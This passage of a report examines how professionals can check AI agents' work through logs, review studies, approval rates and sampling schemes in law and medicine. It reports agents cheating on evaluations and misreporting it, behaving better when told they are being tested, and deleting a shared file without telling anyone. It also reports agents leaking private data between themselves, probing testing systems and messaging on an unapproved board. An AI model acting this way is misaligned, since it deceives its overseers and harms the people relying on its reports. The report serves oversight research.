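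The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Checking each sentence against its source would not have exposed these omissions. The transcripts were far more informative. In them, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). This single research task is weak evidence of how often reports mislead, but it shows that a report can mislead without containing an obviously false sentence.

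The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more models and more ordinary tasks. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating included tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

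These rates measure cheating, not disclosure, so two models with the same rate could differ greatly in how much they tell their users. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the free space would have concluded that the task had gone well.

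A low rate of cheating in a test may also overstate how well a model behaves at work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to one task's instructions saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. Peralice describes these results as very tentative. On other tasks, peralice at first suspected that the automatic graders had bugs, because Fable 5.2's explanations of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the model had given numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the differences mattered.

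*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a supervisor cannot rely on asking an agent whether it did anything wrong. AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack and how. All five models cheated at least some of the time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a prohibited action as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A professional might therefore do better to ask an agent for every message it sent than to ask whether it broke any rules, because the list, though it could still be incomplete, does not depend on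 how the model interprets the rules.

A good result also does not show whether the agent cheated to get it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 traces from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online.

A law partner who reads only the finished brief is in much the same position as an automatic scorer that checks only the answer to a hacking exercise. The settings differ greatly, though, and an agent in a law office has no automatic scorer to fool.

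### What written reasoning can reveal

Reasoning text can be very revealing, as it was in Epoch's test, and a supervisor who finds a remark like Fable 5's should take it seriously. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that an agent did not cheat. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in which it cheated, because the amount it writes varies from one action to the next. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

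Even when there is reasoning to read, it may leave out what changed the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better. The researchers could tell when the reasoning left out the hint's effect because they had compared each model's answers with and without the hint. A lawyer reading an agent's reason for leaving out a case has no such comparison.

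Often little of an agent's reasoning is available to read. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the researchers saw summaries. AISI, a government body that specialises in testing models, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and a small accounting practice is unlikely to get more access than AISI did.

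### Private information in messages between agents

When several agents share a task, a report by the agent in charge may omit what the agents told one another. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) give the example of a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation after sending a patient's complete medical record to another agent.

One study tested five models on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario had a set of sensitive facts, only some of which the task required. The models worked in teams of two agents, with one coordinating the other, and produced 4,979 usable runs. A run counted as a leak if a fact that the task did not require appeared somewhere it should not. The final output leaked such facts in 27.2% of runs, and the messages between agents leaked them in 68.8%.

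Some leak occurred in 68.9% of runs. In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean, so a reviewer who read only the output would have missed about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 ÷ 68.9). According to the abstract, checks of the output alone miss "41.7% of violations", which understates the finding. Hidden leaks occurred in 62.4% of healthcare runs and 34.9% of law runs.

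These figures need some care because the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old and their results varied widely. Messages between agents leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. About half of the runs included an attack, but attacks do not seem to explain the result, since the rate was 69.3% in the runs without one. In smaller tests of four software frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this difference to attacks, which conflicts with its own 69.3% rate for runs without them.

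The definition of a leak is also strict. An unnecessary fact in a message between two agents on the same firm's system has not necessarily reached an outsider. The leak is more serious if the second agent belongs to another company or if other people can read the stored messages.

The tests of safeguards are the most useful part for a professional. In a set of harder tasks without attacks, a filter on the final output, the only part a reviewer reads, cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but the leak rate in internal channels stayed at 31%.

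### What would make a log trustworthy

All of these comparisons rely on a record more dependable than the agent's own account. An action log can be that record if the agent cannot alter it, it covers every system the agent can reach, and someone can compare it with those systems' own records.

Coding agents often keep their transcripts on the same computer where they edit files, so an agent with permission to run commands there could delete a transcript, perhaps while clearing space. The harness can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to storage that the agent's account cannot change. Access to that storage must also be restricted, because a complete log of the constructed case would include the privileged memo.

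It is harder to make a log cover everything an agent does. A log may record that an agent started a sub-agent but not what the sub-agent did. An agent may also reach systems that nobody connected it to. In one faulty, unsolvable AISI test, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert in those systems, which provided evidence that did not depend on the model's own account. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in another cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board that nobody had approved. A log built from a list of approved connections would have missed the board.

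A buyer may not be able to tell from public information how complete a product's log is. The index by Staufer and colleagues describes 30 agents under six categories, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety, but has no separate category for logs. A firm can test a log's completeness by giving the agent a harmless task with known effects, such as sending two emails and changing one file, and checking which of these actions appear in the log.

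### Matching the nine effects

A lawyer can compare the log with outside records in both directions, as in the auditor's tests. Tracing emails from the mail server to the log can reveal one that the log missed, and tracing them from the log to the server can reveal one that the agent tried to send but that never went out. If the harness stores the identifier that the mail system gives each message, a simple program can run both checks and show the lawyer only the differences.

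| Lasting effect | Number | Record outside the log | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | Document system's version history | The agent saved this version |
| Emails | 3 | Mail server's copies | Recipients, times and attachments |
| Edits to shared files | 2 | Version history | Which passages changed |
| Calendar deadline | 1 | Calendar's change history | The agent entered this date |
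| Saved memory note | 1 | AI vendor's memory store | The vendor's two records agree |
| Query to an outside service | 1 | The service's own log, or the firm's network log | The agent contacted the service |

Seven of the nine effects should have a record in the firm's own systems. The memory note does not, and a match for it is weaker evidence because the same company holds both records. The outside service may refuse to share its log.

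Suppose a sub-agent sent the scheduling email and the log missed it. The log would list two emails and the mail server three, so the lawyer could compare them and find the message with the memo attached. This works only if she can tell the agent's messages from her own. If the agent uses her mailbox, the server will show her as the sender of everything, so the agent needs a separate account or at least a label on whatever it sends.

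If the log is complete, however, matching finds neither of the two errors. The agent entered the wrong deadline, so the log and the calendar both contain it. Both records of the email show that it had an attachment. Matching gives the lawyer a list of nine items and good grounds for thinking that little or nothing is missing from it. She still has to open the attachment and compare the deadline with the court's rules.

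Most studies of agent reports do not check whether the log is complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, for example, compared reports with the log and treated the log as the truth. This is reasonable for measuring reports, but it leaves open how often the log is incomplete.

The comparison will also miss any action that appears in neither the log nor the systems someone thought to check. If the agent runs on the firm's own computers, the firm can reduce this risk by sending all the agent's connections through a gateway that records every destination, including unexpected ones. For the query in the constructed case, the gateway would probably show the service's address, the time and the amount of data. With an ordinary encrypted connection, it would not show what the agent told the service about the client.

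## How well people check the output they can see

If a firm sent everything through a gateway, kept a complete log and checked that log against its own systems, little of the AI's work would stay hidden, but someone would still have to read the records. In the constructed case, the attachment and the wrong deadline would both be on the lawyer's screen, but she might not notice them.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The best-known medical experiment on it dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46%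 among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how much radiologists deferred to supposed AI advice, not how well a real tool performed.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

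Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The reasoning scores average all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three flawed cases, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

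However, the comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from that advice helping them. The trial doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial also doesn't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough.

How much doctors defer also depends on how the software presents its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors deferred more when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. They followed a wrong first suggestion 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. With the model's standard output, the figures were 25% and 31%.

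People also sometimes accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The difference may be that a dermatologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the picture again.

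Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on its own, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than those with ordinary resources.

### Reading an agent's steps

The doctors in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people the record of everything an agent had done. They ran three studies, with twelve participants each, on an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

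In one study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed. The participants were employees of a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

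In another study, participants judged whether a finished answer was right, with the full record available beside a summary. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A lawyer reading a log could make the same mistake, because the steps that led to a wrong deadline may look sensible.

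The researchers then built a display that combined what they had learned. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved (a small effect size of 0.18), and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. The study had twelve participants, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

People may not notice when they stop paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with 12 users of everyday AI tools, who could describe lapses in their oversight but often had not recognised them at the time. A professional could therefore sincerely certify that she reviewed an agent's work carefully and be wrong.

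### Law students with cited recommendations

Review worked better in an experiment on default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its lawyers spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that the court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

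The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review real files with or without an AI tool. The tool suggested whether each file met each of seven legal requirements and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the tool answered correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

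This is good evidence that people can review AI work effectively, but most of the improvement may have come from the tool. The tool alone averaged about 93% across the seven requirements, so the students added roughly one percentage point. In the six cases where the debt's chain of ownership had a defect, students found half of the defects with or without the tool.

The task was also unusually easy to review. The students had a list of what each file must contain, and checking a quoted passage is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. In the constructed case, nothing similar prompts the lawyer to open an email attachment. Auditors often work from lists, but none of these experiments tested auditors.

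### What an approval rate shows

Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the user can review one action at a time. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A high approval rate does not by itself show careless review, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one. Someone has to know which requests were dangerous to tell the two reviewers apart.

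In an experiment run by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

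The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a professional would be with a client's files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check was better than manual approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code's users are more demanding with plans, and reject 39% of them. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and it comes before the user has had fifty interruptions. But people may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so neither this figure nor the 97% measures how carefully they review.

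Approval rates also don't measure some of what careful users do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more actions but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who approves actions automatically may still be supervising the agent well if they watch it and stop it when something looks wrong.

Outside programming, Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. They approved 88% of the requests to telephone the airport but 21% of those to post publicly that the user was travelling.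 Some participants may have wanted the phone call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

Another group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. Asking people less often did not make them more careful. (Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison was not fully randomised.)

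### Twice the output, with no rise in reversions

One software company greatly increased its use of AI and, despite what such poor checking would suggest, did not see more mistakes get through, at least by the available measure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect). Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

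Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Either the AI's code was good enough, the automated reviewers caught the errors that people no longer caught, or reversions are a poor measure of error.

A reversion shows that someone noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and chose to undo the change instead of repairing it. A count of reversions therefore leaves out bugs that nobody has found, bugs that a developer fixed with new code, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Reversions per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, but more slowly than output. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change took effect, its author was no more likely to open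 a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right for this company, though their measures would miss slower damage.

The measure would be even worse for a law firm, because nobody can revert an email that the other side has read, and a wrong deadline would look like a success until the real date passed.

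Other evidence suggests that the volume of work reduces scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that did not. Growing trust in AI alone should not have reduced comments on pull requests that did not use it. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

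Programmers also admit to gaps in their own checking. Only a quarter of the 116 surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reported reading every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, which is unsurprising over months of work. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often.

### How long a full check would take

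The lawyer could skim each of the 214 tool calls in the constructed case in thirty seconds. Opening the file a call refers to and deciding whether the call was sensible would take longer, say two minutes. At that pace, checking the whole log would take 428 minutes, or just over seven hours. If she needs 40 minutes to check the brief her client is paying for, the log would take more than ten times as long.

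Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed she would finish the log sooner, in 28 minutes, but those participants let through two fifths of the actions that nobody had asked for. More than three quarters of the log comes after the fiftieth call, so if her attention declined as the paid testers' did, it would be at its worst for most of the log.

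### Can checking cancel the savings?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the effort of checking AI output often cancels out what lawyers gain from using it. A tool's net value is the time it saves minus the effort of verifying its output. Lawyers must verify whatever the tool produces because they have strict duties of honesty, including to the court, while AI models cannot distinguish true statements from false ones and lawyers usually can't see how a model reached its output. As lawyers hand over more work, mistakes become more serious and verification more important. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review, but does not say that lawyers should never use AI.

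Suppose preparing the response by hand would take the lawyer 480 minutes, and instructing the agent takes her 20. Before she checks any of its work, she has saved 460 minutes.

| What she checks | Minutes of checking | Net saving in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | 40 | 420 |
| The brief and the eight other lasting effects | 56 | 404 |
| The brief and all 214 tool calls | 468 | −8 |

On these invented figures, Yuvaraj's argument holds for a lawyer who checks everything but not for one who checks only what the agent left behind, so it depends heavily on how much verification the duties require. Yuvaraj's commentary says lawyers must verify "exhaustively", which is stricter than most of the rules. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists several options for a lawyer who finds verification costly. One is to verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the work, although she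 may still be liable if it is wrong.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes, and that lawyers already check juniors' memos and colleagues' drafts. The second point is a good one, because the effort of checking AI work should be compared with the effort of checking a person's work, rather than with no checking at all. The article adds that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, and that Yuvaraj relies on studies of tools that have since improved.

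A lawyer replying in the comments argued that the burden of verification is as much about what AI omits as about what it includes. The lawyer also argued that it can take a long time to establish that an invented case does not exist, but this point is weaker if a database search settles the matter in minutes.

The experiment by Worledge and colleagues supplies some of the missing data and counts against the strongest version of Yuvaraj's claim. The students were faster and more accurate even though their time included any checking they did. Yuvaraj could fairly answer that they did not check everything, since they accepted some of the tool's mistakes. The design of the tool also matters. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, which the same paper cites, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no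 time. Highlighting shows the reader the relevant source text, which a careful reader of a summary still has to find.

In the constructed case, the lawyer's best use of an hour is to check the brief and the eight other effects, although this leaves 205 of the agent's calls unread.

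## Checking by sample when nobody can read everything

The lawyer could still read twenty of those 205 calls, picked at random. If she found nothing wrong, she would learn something about the other 185, though perhaps less than she hoped. Several professions already accept work that nobody has fully inspected, provided someone competent checks a sample.

### Documents that nobody reads in a lawsuit

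A large company in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for the ones it must hand over to the other side. Lawyers therefore read and label a few thousand, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. People review the documents near the top, and nobody reads most of those near the bottom. Judge Andrew Peck approved this method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an American case with about three million documents, and wrote that the federal rules do not require perfection.

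Lawyers can estimate what the software missed by sampling the documents it discarded. Suppose the software finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000. The lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discards and find that 15 of them, or 1%, are relevant. If the same share holds for all 90,000, the software missed about 900. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is then 8,000 out of about 8,900, or about 90%.

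That figure is imprecise. With 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 500 to 1,500, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. The estimate also depends on how accurately the reader judges the sample. If the sample contains 20 relevant documents and the reader recognises only 15, the best estimate of the number missed should be 1,200, which lowers estimated recall to 87%.

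Recall also counts every document equally. If one of the 90,000 discards is an email that would decide the case, the chance that it is among the 1,500 sampled is 1.7%. The plan in *Da Silva Moore* was to check 2,399 random discards for highly relevant documents. This would probably expose software that regularly discarded such documents, but not software that had discarded only one.

Courts accept these limits partly because the alternatives are no better. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers use keywords to search about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but samples of the documents they had not retrieved showed that they had found about 20%. In a 2011 comparison by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, reviewers who used software found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while reviewers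 who read everything found about 59%.

### Cervical smears

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have followed a sampling rule for decades. A technician checks each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, and in the United States the laboratory usually reports a negative result without a doctor seeing the slide. Congress tightened the law in 1988, after the Wall Street Journal reported on laboratories that paid technicians by the slide and let them work too fast.

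The federal rules now require a laboratory to have a second, more senior person rescreen at least 10% of the cases that technicians read as negative. These must include some random cases and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. The laboratory cannot report the selected results until the second reading is finished. When it finds a serious abnormality in a patient, it must also recheck any negative slides it holds for her from the previous five years.

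Suppose a technician reads 5,000 smears a year as negative, but 50 of them contain abnormal cells. A random tenth would include about five of those. Even if the second reader catches all five, 45 women still receive a wrong result. Rescreening works much better as a check on the technician, because a supervisor who sees five errors in 500 slides can tell that something is wrong. Choosing more cases from high-risk patients helps, but each patient still has to rely mostly on the first reading.

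For that reason the rules also limit the first reader's pace. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each technician and reassesses it at least every six months. The Texas and California laws on reviewing AI records and messages set no similar limit, so a doctor could approve 500 AI-written notes in a day without exceeding any limit in those laws.

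In 1998 the FDA went further and approved AutoPap, a machine that could exempt up to a quarter of the slides it processed from human review. As with the eye test for diabetics, the maker's evidence of accuracy replaced a person's check on those slides.

### What a clean sample proves

If a random sample of 300 items contains no errors, the error rate among all the items is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of the items were wrong, each one drawn would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a sample with no errors even less likely. At the same confidence level, a sample of *n* items with no errors shows that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors.

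Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on what is being checked. It might be excellent for spelling mistakes in meeting notes, but in 10,000 prescriptions it could mean 100 patients with the wrong drug.

The lawyer in the constructed case has a harder problem, because she wants to find the errors in one job. Two of the 214 calls were harmful. If she reads 20 calls at random, the chance that she misses both is (194 × 193) ÷ (214 × 213), or about 82%, so she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one. The table gives her chances for other numbers of faulty calls.

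| Faulty calls among the 214 | Chance that a random 20 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 21 | 89% |
| 43 | 99% |

If the agent had searched the wrong state's law in a fifth of its calls, she would almost certainly notice from a sample. But to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the two harmful calls, she would have to read 166 of the 214, so sampling would save her little reading. Both harmful calls left lasting effects, so she would do much better to check every call that left one and sample only the rest.

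Sampling detects more faults over many jobs. If the firm reads 20 random calls from each of 50 cases, the resulting 1,000 calls are enough to reveal most faults that affect 1% of the agent's calls. This is weaker evidence than 1,000 calls from 1,000 separate cases, because an agent that makes a mistake once in a case is likely to repeat it there. The firm could then change the agent's settings before the next case, but that would be too late for the client whose privileged memo had already gone to the other side.

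### Garfield and the surveyors

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The regulator's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes it as the first purely AI-based firm the SRA had authorised. According to the Law Gazette, approval took eight months and came with conditions. The system must not propose case law, and the client has to approve every step.

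Philip Young, Garfield's founder, began by checking all of its output himself, but acknowledged that this would not be viable if the business took off. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, he said he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the documents. The firm is still licensed, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as the firm's head of legal practice. Clients cannot use such a register to find out whether he has started sampling, because it covers a firm's managers and permitted activities but not how much of its output anyone reads.

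After the change, the client would still read every document, because the client approves each step. A builder who is owed £3,000 can check the amount and the customer's name, but probably wouldn't notice if the letter claimed interest on the wrong legal basis. The lawyer's sample therefore has to concentrate on the errors that clients are unlikely to catch.

An error rate estimated from a risk-based sample must also account for the size of each group. Suppose the system produces 1,000 documents, and Young considers 100 of them risky because the debt is disputed or unusually large. He reads 50 of the risky ones and finds five errors, then reads 50 of the other 900 and finds one. This suggests about 10 errors among the risky documents and 18 among the others, or 2.8% of the total. Dividing the six errors by the 100 documents he read would give 6%, because half of those documents came from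 the risky group. The sample also suggests that most of the errors are in documents he considered safe, although one error is weak evidence for that. If he had read only risky documents, he would have had no estimate for the other 900.

RICS, the professional body for surveyors, has a standard called *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, which has bound its members and the firms it regulates since 9 March 2026. When a firm produces too many AI outputs to practically assess each one, the standard calls for regular checks on randomly chosen outputs.

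Checking a random sample suits a firm that uses AI to value 10,000 homes for a mortgage lender. Suppose the system overvalues flats above shops, and 200 of the homes are such flats. A random sample of 300 homes would contain about six of them, which might be enough for an experienced surveyor to see the pattern and recheck all 200. If the system had instead misread the floor area of one house, the sample would have a 3% chance of including that house.

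### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing a move from full review to sampling in medicine, and has published far more detail than Garfield has. The state's Office of AI Policy can agree with a licensing agency to relax a rule temporarily for one company. Its first medical agreement lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

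Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has been issued. From then on they check between 5% and 10% each month. The agreement covers 190 drugs, so 250 renewals would average little more than one per drug, and the first phase could easily have missed a dangerous fault with a particular medicine. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance.

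Later agreements have similar stages. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health's goes further by diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams for it.

| Company | Checked before issue | Checked afterwards | Later sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 renewals in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random, monthly |
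| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two doctors | Weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops | At least 10% a month |

The thresholds that the Utah Office of AI Policy set out for Legion are stricter than they may sound but leave room for error. The company would pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would be compatible with a rate of about 1.6%.

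Doctronic's early results would not have met those thresholds. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it was too cautious.

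The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. No second doctor routinely checked the 91% that the first doctor approved, so any mistakes the first doctor missed would usually be counted as appropriate renewals. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. However, doctors often disagree about such decisions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a 98% threshold may require more agreement than two doctors would reach.

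The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about nosebleeds, a patient on a blood thinner such as apixaban, which is on Doctronic's list, could look suitable for a renewal. In a related objection, the American College of Physicians wrote to the medical board that a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. The college opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

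In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. That reason will no longer apply once the pilot leaves its first phase.

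In the third phase, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any particular dangerous renewal. The pilot has other safeguards too. Pharmacists know which renewals came from AI and can refer them to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time. For Nolla Health and similar pilots, a critical failure also brings back full review. This matters because a sample protects later patients only if a bad result changes how later renewals are handled.

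Each renewal carries a doctor's name, even if no doctor has read it. The agreement says the licensing agency will not take action against a doctor whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Yet the state's published answers say that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients can still sue, so the name still helps them seek compensation, but it no longer shows that someone the state could discipline for carelessness has considered the prescription.

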